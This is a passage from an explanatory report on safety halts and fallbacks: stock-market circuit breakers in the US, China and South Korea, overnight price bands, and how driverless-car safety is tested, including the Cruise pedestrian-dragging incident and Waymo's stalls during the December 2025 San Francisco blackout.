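| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
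| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the breaker tripped one second after the market opened, before most shares in the index had opened on their listing exchanges. Under the index calculation used in 2015, it would probably have tripped later or not at all.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. All 9,000-plus listed securities stopped trading in time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was judging its members' own rules. It also overstated its results by writing in its summary that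 price quotes settled at volatility levels similar to January's. The detailed results show this only for funds, while other shares settled at the higher level typical of that spring.

The link to the futures market was a weak point. CME's staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. In those minutes, traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts after trading in the underlying shares had stopped.

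Futures had their own limit, a 5 per cent fall overnight. They reached it before shares opened on three of the four days, so traders couldn't tell from the futures price whether shares were about to open 5 per cent down or 10. In October 2020 CME widened the limit to 7 per cent. It also arranged for futures to restart five minutes before shares after a Level 1 or 2 halt, which gives traders a price to work from when shares reopen.

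The working group recommended keeping the thresholds and making the rules permanent. It also identified the index as a single point of failure, because one company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates it. The company said it would arrange for a separate organisation to calculate a backup.

### What would have happened without the halt

The working group's main evidence is that prices became steadier after trading resumed. But if a breaker trips only at the most volatile moments, prices will tend to be steadier afterwards even if the halt has no effect. Suppose prices on a turbulent day typically move 0.2 per cent a minute and, by chance, 1 per cent in the worst minute. If a halt begins in that minute, movements after trading resumes will probably be nearer 0.2 per cent, and the halt will appear to have cut volatility by four-fifths.

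To measure a halt's effect, researchers must estimate how the same day would have gone without it. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under study. The paper finds that the March halts raised volatility and spreads immediately after reopening, but also increased trading and supported purchases of the shares that had fallen most. On balance, it favours the halts. Choosing the comparison group is difficult because a market-wide halt stops every American share, so the comparison must come from another day, another market or shares that the crisis affected differently.

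The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also studied the four halts. It reports that selling pressure eased afterwards and prices became more informative. Its researchers found that traders held back just before the halts, which is evidence against a magnet effect (selling that speeds up as a halt approaches). Summaries of the study seem to conflict on trading costs. According to an abstract published by John Lothian News, these costs fell after the halts, while Investment Executive reports that spreads widened.

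Two days are close to being examples of a large fall without a halt. On 24 August 2015 live prices fell more than 7 per cent, but the faulty index prevented a halt. SPY had risen above its opening price by 9:40, when a halt would still have been in force. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07 per cent and then began to rise without a halt. On all four days with a halt, the index fell further after trading resumed. Taken literally, this comparison suggests that halts prolong a fall, but it is no more reliable than the working group's comparison, because a market that falls 7 per cent may have received worse news.

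The four halts also happened within eight trading days, during a single crisis. The Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates and announcing emergency lending at the same time, so the halts provide much less evidence than four separate tests would.

An exchange could in principle decide at random whether to halt trading each time the index fell 7 per cent, much as a lender can approve some declined applicants at random. But the index fell that far on only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021. At that rate, it would take more than 70 years to collect ten days with a halt and ten without.

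### Trading through the night

Since late 2024 the SEC has approved longer trading hours at several exchanges. Five of them, including Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, were due to start overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on 6 December 2026 (Walia, 2026, *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies*). The main New York Stock Exchange is keeping its existing hours (Mint, *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*).

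Fewer people trade at night, so one large order can move a price further. In a proposal quoted by FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*, the exchanges argued that the purpose of price bands applies "with equal, if not greater, force" overnight. The overnight bands that the SEC approved in August are nonetheless looser than the daytime ones. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the bands stay fixed all night and are based on two reference prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 per cent below the lower price, and the upper band is 20 per cent above the higher one.

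Suppose a share closes at $50 and rises to $54 on evening news. Its overnight bands are

lower band = 0.80 × $50 = $40

upper band = 1.20 × $54 = $64.80.

The share could therefore fall 26 per cent from its latest price before reaching a limit. Trading doesn't pause automatically at the limit. The listing exchange may halt the share, but it can't then reopen trading until the night session ends. An investor caught by a halt at 9:30 p.m. would have to wait six and a half hours to sell. The SEC's reason for the delay is that more buyers and sellers will be present by then. But the length of the halt could make staff reluctant to call one, and somebody has to be watching at night to make the decision.

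The market-wide thresholds don't apply overnight. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a paper by the trading firm Optiver, criticises the lack of coordination between share and futures markets outside regular hours. Under the limits that CME adopted in 2020, S&P 500 futures can't fall more than 7 per cent overnight, while a single share can fall 20 per cent or more. In a severe fall, traders could still sell shares but would have difficulty hedging with futures, which might make them less willing to buy. Neither the overnight bands nor the daytime ones apply between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m. The exchanges chose 4 a.m. so that prices could adjust freely to companies' morning announcements.

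The exchanges describe the overnight bands as temporary and will use data from the first months to propose permanent ones. They will be able to measure how often shares reach a 20 per cent band, but not whether a 10 per cent band would have protected investors better, because all ordinary shares follow the same rule. The exchanges could test this directly by assigning different bands at random to similar shares, which they could not do with a market-wide halt.

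## Trading halts in China in 2016 and South Korea in 2026

A trading halt can affect prices before it begins, because investors can see the index approaching a known threshold. If they sell early for fear that the market will close, their sales bring the halt closer, which is called the magnet effect. If this effect is strong, a circuit breaker helps cause the falls it is meant to interrupt. China withdrew a market-wide circuit breaker after four trading days in January 2016, and its regulator cited the magnet effect. South Korea has kept its halts through a year in which they were triggered more often than ever before.

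### Why a halt might attract sellers

The argument has four premises, and evidence could refute each of them.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Some investors can't afford to wait until a halt ends | They can hold their shares, or protect themselves in another market, at little cost |
| They know how close the threshold is | The exchange keeps the threshold secret or varies it at random |
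| They sell earlier than they otherwise would | Order records show no extra selling as the index nears the threshold |
| Their early sales push the price down | Buyers take the extra shares, and the fall slows |

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, modelled traders who would prefer to spread their trades over time. An investor who has to sell 10 million shares today might plan to sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon. If a halt might close the market at noon, selling 8 million in the morning is safer, but it pushes the price down further and makes the halt more likely. This result depends on the deadline, because if most large sellers could easily wait until the next day, they would have no reason to hurry. Subrahmanyam also considered two linked markets, only one of which has a breaker. Traders who fear a halt move to the other market, and prices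 there become more volatile.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives a magnet effect from a model without large traders, in which optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares. Nobody can sell during a halt, but bad news can still arrive, so an investor with borrowed money could lose everything before trading resumes. Optimists therefore cut their borrowing as the threshold approaches, and the price falls until more pessimistic investors are willing to hold the shares. As a result, the same bad news moves prices more when the threshold is near. Evidence that volatility doesn't depend on the distance to the threshold, or that borrowers can hedge during a halt, would count against the model. A halt can still leave investors better off if it mainly prevents irrational speculation.

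A fall that speeds up near a threshold doesn't prove a magnet effect, because falling prices lead lenders to demand repayment and turn stop-loss orders into sales whether or not the exchange has a breaker. A proper test would compare the fall with one of the same size that had no threshold ahead of it.

### China's thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent

On 1 January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5 per cent in either direction from the previous close stopped share trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day.

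On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of 2016, the index was down 5 per cent soon after 1:10 p.m. Trading paused for 15 minutes. Within about six minutes of resuming, the fall reached 7 per cent and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the index fell 5 per cent in the first 15 minutes. The fall reached 7 per cent a few minutes after the pause, and the market closed at about 10 a.m. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the breaker from the next day. Its spokesman said that the breaker was not the main cause of the fall, but that some investors had accelerated the fall by trading early as the threshold approached.

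The narrow gap between the thresholds was a fault in itself. After the pause, a further fall of 2.1 per cent was enough to close the market. Under the American thresholds of 7 and 13 per cent, the index has to fall another 6.5 per cent after the first halt to trigger the second. If prices on a turbulent day moved at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent a minute, the chance of a further 2.1 per cent fall within an hour of reopening would be more than a third, while the chance of a further 6.5 per cent fall would be less than 1 per cent. China's pause would therefore often have led to a closure even if nobody had sold early.

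However, chance is a poor explanation for the speed, because at the same volatility the index would cover the gap within six minutes less than 1 per cent of the time. A rush to sell before the closure would explain it, but so would orders that built up during the pause, or a market much more volatile than the one in the example.

Chinese investors also had unusually good reasons to sell quickly. They faced a closure for the rest of the day, and hedging was difficult because the authorities had severely restricted trading in index futures the previous September. Anyone who bought shares after the pause could not sell them until the next trading day, which discouraged buyers.

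Investors had other reasons to sell that week. A survey published on 4 January showed manufacturing shrinking, and on 7 January the central bank set a weaker reference rate for the yuan. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders, which the regulator had imposed during the 2015 crash, was about to expire. Investors who expected those shareholders to sell had a reason to sell first, even without a circuit breaker.

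Prices kept falling after the regulator removed the breaker, and Shanghai's main index lost more than a fifth of its value in January. The breaker therefore can't have been the main cause of the decline, but it may well have made two bad days worse. On both days when the CSI 300 fell 5 per cent with the breaker in force, its loss grew to about 7 per cent. On 11 and 26 January, with no breaker, it closed down about 5 and 6 per cent. These figures are consistent with the regulator's account, but four days with different news are too few to confirm it.

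### Studies of daily price limits

Daily price limits on single shares, which many Asian exchanges use, provide larger samples. In *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied ordinary shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011, when most could move no more than 10 per cent from the previous day's close. For days on which a share hit its limit, they estimated the probability that each trade would move the price further in that direction. This probability fell as the price approached the limit, a cooling-off effect, whereas a magnet effect should have raised it. The cooling-off effect occurred for both price rises and falls, and was stronger for falls.

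Their figures for the last 16 trades before a limit show a similar pattern. When a share was falling during a generally rising market, the average trade lowered its price by 0.059 per cent at the start of the sequence, 0.085 per cent a few trades later and 0.063 per cent at the end. Part of that slowdown is mechanical, because a share 0.05 per cent above its limit can't fall by 0.08 per cent. This problem affects the estimates of direction less. If anything, the choice of days biases the results against the finding, because it leaves out days when a share came close to its limit and then recovered.

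Studies of other markets have produced different results. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards their upper limit, with only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. This fits poorly with the theory that investors rush to trade because they fear being unable to sell. Findings on large investors also differ. Wan and colleagues infer that institutions helped to cool trading in China, but they cite a study of the Tehran exchange in which institutions contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors.

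A share at its daily limit can still trade at that price if there are both buyers and sellers, and its owner can still sell other shares. A market-wide halt removes both options. The Chinese study therefore weakens the claim that any visible threshold attracts sellers, but it doesn't contradict the regulator's explanation of January 2016.

### South Korea's sidecar

South Korea has a market-wide breaker and a milder mechanism called the sidecar, which it adopted in 1996. The sidecar suspends only program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once. It is meant to stop a sharp move in futures from spreading to shares. Suppose a basket of shares costs 1,000 and a futures contract on the same basket drops to 950. A program can profit from the difference by buying the contract and selling the shares, which pushes share prices down too. A sell-side sidecar blocks those sales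 for five minutes.

Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, and 뉴스토마토's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026) describe the rules for the main market, whose index is the KOSPI:

| | Sidecar | Market-wide breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | KOSPI 200 futures up or down 5 per cent for one minute | KOSPI down 8 per cent for one minute |
| What stops | Program orders in the same direction as the move | Trading in all shares on the market |
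| Length | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |

While a sidecar is in force, individual investors can place ordinary orders, and futures keep trading. The market-wide breaker also stops futures and options linked to shares, and investors can cancel orders but can't enter new ones. When the 20 minutes end, the exchange matches orders at a single price for another 10 minutes before normal trading resumes. Further stages follow at falls of 15 and 20 per cent, and the last ends trading for the day.

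On the Kosdaq, the secondary market, a sidecar requires futures to move 6 per cent and the share index to move 3 per cent in the same direction.

### Sixty-four sidecars and eleven market-wide halts

In *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, Im (2026) counted 49 sidecars on the KOSPI and 32 on the Kosdaq in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with 26 and 19 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. On 13 October, KOSPI 200 futures fell 5.08 per cent and triggered the first KOSPI sidecar since 20 August (뉴스토마토, *코스피, 4%대 급락…두 달 만에 매도 사이드카*, 2026). By 4 December, the totals for the year had reached 64 on the KOSPI, an average of more than one a week, and 42 on the Kosdaq (세계일보, *'검은 금요일' 코스피, 5% 급락…7거래일만에 상승세 꺾여*).

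The market-wide breaker halted the KOSPI only six times before 2026. 세계일보's *코스피, 8%대 급락에 서킷브레이커…20분간 매매중단후 재개* counts 11 more halts between 4 March and 6 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) calls the November halt the tenth of the year, but 이 (2026) had already counted ten by 15 October in *코스피·코스닥 동반 ‘서킷’… 하이닉스 -11%·삼성전기 -16% 폭락*.

Two of the halts came in March, seven in June and July, and one each in October and November. 헤럴드경제 (2026) links the first four to the conflict between the United States and Iran, a jump in oil prices, fears of higher American interest rates and a fall in American technology shares. *4% 떨어진 건 일도 아냐” 밥 먹듯 사이드카* (문, 2026) reported that both the KOSPI and the Kosdaq halted on two consecutive days in late July. The November halt came after the American midterm elections, as investors feared the result would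 slow the construction of AI data centres.

### Whether the sidecar makes falls worse

Critics argue that the sidecar delays sales instead of preventing them. Orders build up during the suspension and reach the market together when it ends, which could amplify the fall, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market*. On several days a sell-side sidecar did come before a market-wide halt. 헤럴드경제, Financial News' *'Black Tuesday' KOSPI Falls More Than 9%, Retreats to the 6,100 Level* (2026) and 이, in *'검은 목요일' 코스피·코스닥 8%대 급락…서킷브레이커 발동*, give the times for three of them:

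| Day | KOSPI sidecar | Market-wide halt | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 11:12 a.m. | 12:10 p.m. | 58 minutes |
| 28 July | 9:06 a.m. | 10:13 a.m. | 67 minutes |
| 15 October | 9:07 a.m. | 12:38 p.m. | About 3½ hours |

Gaps of an hour or more before the halt suggest that later selling mainly drove the market to the second threshold. If the delayed orders had done so, the halt should have followed soon after the five minutes ended.

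The record doesn't show that sidecars prevent halts either. By 28 July the KOSPI had had 22 sell-side sidecars and eight market-wide halts, so at least 14 of the sidecars did not lead to a halt. But many falls of 5 per cent would stop short of 8 per cent even without a sidecar. The index also moved in different directions after the halts. On 26 June it was down 8.19 per cent at the halt and 7.30 per cent about an hour later. On 28 July it was down 8.02 per cent at the halt and closed down 10.84 per cent.

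The critics Lee cites also expect a magnet effect, in which investors rush to place orders before a sidecar blocks program trading. This is less plausible than a rush before a market-wide halt. A sidecar delays program traders by only five minutes, and they can sell futures in the meantime. The market-wide breaker lasts four times as long and also closes the futures market, so the incentive to sell early should be much stronger as the KOSPI approaches a fall of 8 per cent.

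The Korean market in 2026 is a poor test of this, because leveraged funds could also accelerate price moves. Investors had put large sums into such funds tied to a few chipmakers. Suppose a fund has $100 million and promises twice the daily return of one company's shares, so it needs $200 million of exposure to them. If the shares fall 10 per cent, the fund loses $20 million and its exposure drops to $180 million. With $80 million left, it needs only $160 million of exposure, so it has to sell $20 million of it. These sales increase with the size of the fall, whether or not a threshold is near.

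Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee that some correction was inevitable because the market had overheated. On 31 July, two days after the second of the late-July halts, the KOSPI rose 17.9 per cent, which suggests that panic had pushed prices too low. But on 4 December it closed at 5,242, about 41 per cent below its level before the halt of 26 June, which supports Shin's view over the longer period. His argument answers only the criticism that the sidecar failed to stop the decline, since a five-minute suspension can't change what shares are worth. The sidecar could still have made the decline more or less volatile.

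### A threshold that trips too often

A breaker that trips every few days also loses its value as a warning. 서 (2026), in *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다*, argues that investors may come to treat the alarm as everyday noise, as Citigroup's traders did with their pop-ups. Unlike those pop-ups, the sidecar works even when ignored, because the exchange blocks the orders automatically. Korea Exchange has rejected calls for immediate abolition on similar grounds, saying the sidecar exists to stop shocks passing between futures and shares, according to 박 (2026), in *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*.

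Of the first 42 KOSPI sidecars of the year, 20 blocked program purchases after prices rose. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* describes one that tripped when shares rose on hopes of a market stabilisation fund. That sidecar held back program buyers while the government was trying to support prices.

The present rules date from 2001, and their fixed percentage thresholds are reached far more often in turbulent markets than in calm ones. If daily price changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the market would end a day up or down by at least 5 per cent about once in 1.7 million days. With a standard deviation of 3 per cent, it would do so about one day in ten. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but the number of trips still rises much faster than volatility.

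The exchange could instead set the sidecar's threshold at, say, three standard deviations of recent daily changes, which would be 3 per cent in the calm market and 9 per cent in the turbulent one. But the market-wide breaker trips at 8 per cent, so in a turbulent market it would usually act before the sell-side sidecar. To avoid this, the exchange would have to raise both thresholds and accept larger falls at the most dangerous times.

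A trigger based on the gap between futures and share prices would suit the sidecar's purpose better. Im notes that the mechanism makes it hard to tell a real risk of disruption from a temporary adjustment between the two markets. When the Kosdaq sidecar tripped on 6 November, for example, Kosdaq 150 futures were down 7.84 per cent and the shares in the index were down 8.10 per cent. The futures stood at 1,029 and the share index at 1,027, so a program had no obvious profit to make by buying futures and selling shares. The sidecar blocked program sales even though futures were not leading the fall. But a trigger based on the gap would need current share prices. An index that still contained yesterday's prices, like the American one on 24 August 2015, would show a gap that didn't exist.

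### The American and Hong Kong alternatives

The United States introduced a sidecar in 1988, after the October 1987 crash, and abolished it in 1999. Lee writes that the SEC had found that halts could undermine price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth. The Korea JoongAng Daily gives a different reason, that the sidecar had done little to slow falls. The American trigger, a 12-point fall in S&P 500 futures, had also become far too sensitive, because 12 points was more than 4 per cent in 1988 but only about 1 per cent by early 1999. Korea's threshold is a percentage, so the American decision is weaker evidence against Korea's sidecar than Korean critics suggest.

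Hong Kong restricts the price of a share without halting trading. Its Volatility Control Mechanism compares the price at which a major share is about to trade with its price five minutes earlier. If the difference exceeds a limit, the share can trade only within a set price band for the next five minutes. With a limit of 10 per cent and an earlier price of HK$100, an order that would trade at HK$89 triggers the mechanism, and the share can then trade only between HK$90 and HK$110. Unlike the American Limit Up-Limit Down scheme, the mechanism doesn't lead to a full pause. Investors therefore have less reason to fear being unable to sell, as long as someone is willing to buy at HK$90.

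If nobody is willing to buy within the band, sell orders pile up at its edge. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, examined this problem in a simulation with 1,000 traders and one share worth 10,000. With no rule in force, a burst of erroneous sell orders pushed the price down by about 2,050. They then tested a price limit and a circuit breaker, both of which compared the current price with an earlier one. When the rules used the price from 10,000 orders earlier and allowed a move of 100, the average fall was 315 under either rule. When they used the price from 2,000 orders earlier and allowed a move of 20, the fall was 302 with the price limit and 207 with the circuit breaker.

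The price limit did worse because it moved down before the old sell orders expired. Sell orders priced below the limit were raised to it, so each time the limit fell, it left another layer of unsold shares above it. Those shares had to be bought before the price could recover. When the researchers rejected orders below the limit instead of repricing them, the price limit did about as well as the breaker in the same setting.

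Mizuta and Yagi limit their finding to erroneous orders and single shares. Their simulated traders ignore the threshold, so the comparison leaves out the main objection to circuit breakers, that traders rush to sell before a halt. The period of erroneous orders also keeps running during a halt, so a halt helps simply by using up some of that time. That situation resembles Knight Capital's faulty router more than Seoul in 2026, where most investors who sold meant to.

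## Driverless cars, rare crashes and unsafe stops

Stopping a driverless car can be dangerous, because it may be in the middle of a junction, on a fast road or on top of a person, whereas a trading halt on a stock exchange leaves every share where it is until the market reopens. Shadow-mode trials are also less informative for driving, because each turn of the wheel changes the situation that follows. Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive for years before its death count is much evidence of how safe it is.

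### Shadow driving at Tesla

Driving software can run in shadow mode while a person drives. Tesla announced the practice for its new cars in 2016. According to Teslarati, the cars would log each time the Autopilot software would have acted and compare that with what the driver did. Tesla needed such statistics to persuade regulators that the software was safe. A year earlier, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed more broadly that "when one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fortune, 2015).

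Engineers play a larger part in that learning in later descriptions. The newsletter Dynamically Typed summarises a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led the programme. Tesla's cars carried 221 triggers, hand-written rules for recognising situations worth examining. The company ran new models silently, observed their predictions and adjusted the triggers to collect more training examples.

Tesla needs triggers because people couldn't review every disagreement between the software and the driver. If a million cars each drove 30 miles a day and the software disagreed with the driver once every ten miles, the fleet would log three million disagreements a day. But triggers select unusual scenes, so Tesla would also need a random sample of ordinary driving to estimate how often the software is wrong.

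A disagreement between the software and the driver doesn't show who was right, either. The software may decide to brake for a plastic bag that the driver ignores, or for a child the driver hasn't seen. Predictions about other road users are easier to score. If the software predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, the next few seconds of the recording show whether it did.

Outsiders can check very little of what Tesla says about shadow mode. No reliable public account from 2026 shows how much the company still uses it or how often its software and its drivers disagree. Outsiders can, however, compare Musk's forecasts with events. Electrek (2025) reported that he predicted Tesla would offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the end of 2025, and that people who had worked on the technology disagreed with him about how close it was. In a question from January 2026, California's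 utilities regulator still gave Tesla as an example of a "drivered" vehicle with driverless features. The question appears in Waymo (2026), a regulatory filing by the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

In a car with a supervising driver, unlike in a shadow run, the software's actions take effect until the driver intervenes. Engineers can therefore see how the software handles the results of its own earlier actions. When the driver does intervene, they can't see whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

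### Twenty steps after the first disagreement

A lender's counterfactual gap concerns one decision about one applicant, but in driving the gap widens with every step. Suppose a driver overtakes a cyclist when the software would have slowed down and stayed behind her. Two seconds later the cyclist is behind the car. The log can't show how the software would have followed her, and the software's next plan starts from a position it would not have reached.

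If the driver and the software choose the same action with probability 0.95 at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that they are still together after 20 steps is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

At one step every half second, 20 steps take ten seconds of driving. The chance that they are still together after 30 seconds is 5 per cent. Raising the agreement at each step to 0.99 would increase that chance to about 55 per cent.

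Real disagreements cluster, which makes the average misleading. Suppose nine drives in ten are on an empty road, where the two always agree, and the tenth goes through a busy junction, where they agree on half the steps. The average agreement is again 95 per cent. After 20 steps, 90 per cent of all drives are still together, which looks much better than 36 per cent. But among the drives through the junction, only about one in a million is still together, so the log follows the software's own route for longest on the easiest roads.

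Small errors can also add up without appearing serious in the log. Suppose the software would steer 5 centimetres too far to the right at each step. The driver keeps the car in the centre of the lane, so every entry shows a disagreement of 5 centimetres. If the software were driving, the car would be a metre off centre after 20 steps unless the software corrected the drift. The log can't show whether the software would have corrected it, because the car never left the centre.

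A simulator can take over from the log at the first disagreement and let the software continue. This requires a model of how everyone else would have responded. If the simulated car brakes where the real driver didn't, and the simulator only replays the recorded traffic, the car behind will drive through it. If the simulated drivers are more considerate than real ones, the software will look safer than it is.

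### The rule of three

A developer must eventually let the software drive and count the crashes. If there are none, the count still sets an upper limit on how dangerous the software is likely to be. Suppose each of n independent trials causes a crash with probability p. The chance of no crashes at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

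n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 miles without a crash, for example, the bound is about three crashes per 1,000 miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, which reports the calculation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet must drive

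2.996 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12½ years. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Driverless Future correctly objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. By its figures, 35,091 people died in 32,166 crashes, so the correction raises the distance by only about 9 per cent, to 300 million miles.

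The test is also hard to pass, even for a fleet safer than human drivers. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, and would have none only 5 per cent of the time. A fleet with half the human death rate would pass 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of that rate would pass 74 per cent of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

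Proving that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to establish a 20 per cent improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44. Chance alone commonly changes such a count by six or seven, so a shorter test couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The paper criticises the statistical approximation behind this and similar estimates as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

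### Mileage, near-misses and simulation

In 2016 the most experienced developer had driven about 1.3 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock thought that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive enough miles. In December 2025 Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gave the company's total as more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. Even if nobody had died, the upper bound on the death rate would be three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. But Waymo now provides about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site relaying an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*. If we assume five miles a ride, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about two years.

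Those miles won't all test the same software. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* points out that developers keep revising it, so no single version will cover hundreds of millions of miles until fleets are massive. If a company drives 10 million miles a month and updates the software monthly, the rule of three gives each version, taken alone, an upper bound about 27 times the human death rate. Evidence from earlier versions helps only to the extent that the changes were harmless, which is hard to prove. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, defends the calculation as a check on optimism, because a safety claim that fails even on the assumption that nothing has changed will also fail in practice.

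The same contribution argues that nobody starts from complete ignorance, because developers take precautions before a car goes on the road. Suppose an expert sees a 90 per cent chance that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 10 per cent chance that it is ten times the human rate. After 50 million miles without a death, that 10 per cent falls to about 0.05 per cent. If the 10 per cent chance is instead that the car is twice as dangerous as a human driver, the same miles reduce it only to about 4 per cent. Mileage can therefore rule out a very dangerous car much faster than it can detect a moderately dangerous one.

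Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner. Americans suffered about 77 road injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse. Waymo says its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). This is the company's own figure, but a difference that large over so many miles is unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths may not have fallen by as much, since software could avoid common collisions at junctions and still have a rare, lethal fault on fast roads.

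Near-misses are even more frequent. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, and disruption to emergency services. Such reports can reveal a fault before it injures anyone. Estimating a crash rate from them is harder, because software that reacts faster than a person may pass closer to a cyclist without being more likely to hit her, but it may also pass close because it hasn't detected her.

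Simulation can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times with small variations, which no fleet could do safely on a street. However, it can only test scenes that somebody has recorded or thought of, and any errors in its model of the car's sensors carry over into the results. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* therefore proposes using simulation alongside test tracks and supervised driving, followed by careful monitoring once customers ride in the cars. If the crash rate looks too high, the developer restricts where the cars may drive and puts safety drivers back in them. This is a circuit breaker with a human driver as its fallback state, but it works over days or weeks, and a car in trouble needs a fallback within seconds.

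### The Cruise car that moved again

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over while the woman was pinned underneath. The taxi dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

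Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side collision, because it takes the car out of traffic. The software pulled over as designed, but in this situation the car should have stayed stopped. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location. Cruise commissioned the analysis, but that is little reason to doubt findings so unfavourable to the company.

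Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, that after some collisions the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The defect was therefore in the fallback. The fallback also relied on the same perception of the scene that had just failed, so one mistake about the woman's position disabled both the ordinary driving and the protection against its errors.

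A designer can estimate when a car should move after a collision. Suppose that standing in the lane leads to a second collision once in 1,000 stops, and that dragging a person is 20 times as bad as a typical second collision. Moving is then better only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below

(1/1,000) / 20 = 1 in 20,000.

After an impact that the sensors can't explain, hardly any estimate will be that certain. The car should stay still by default until somebody has looked, and move only if there is positive evidence that it's safe. A remote operator could look through the car's cameras, if one answers promptly and the cameras show the ground beneath the car.

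The authorities could stop the whole fleet by suspending its permits, but this safeguard was slow because they depended on Cruise for the evidence to justify using it. The company at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. Cruise acknowledges that the department did so partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

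### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo's cars request human help more readily, and on 20 December 2025 cars waiting for that help blocked streets in San Francisco. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes wait for a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but by evening requests were arriving faster than staff could answer them.

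The times below come from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that blocks traffic |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume |
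| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
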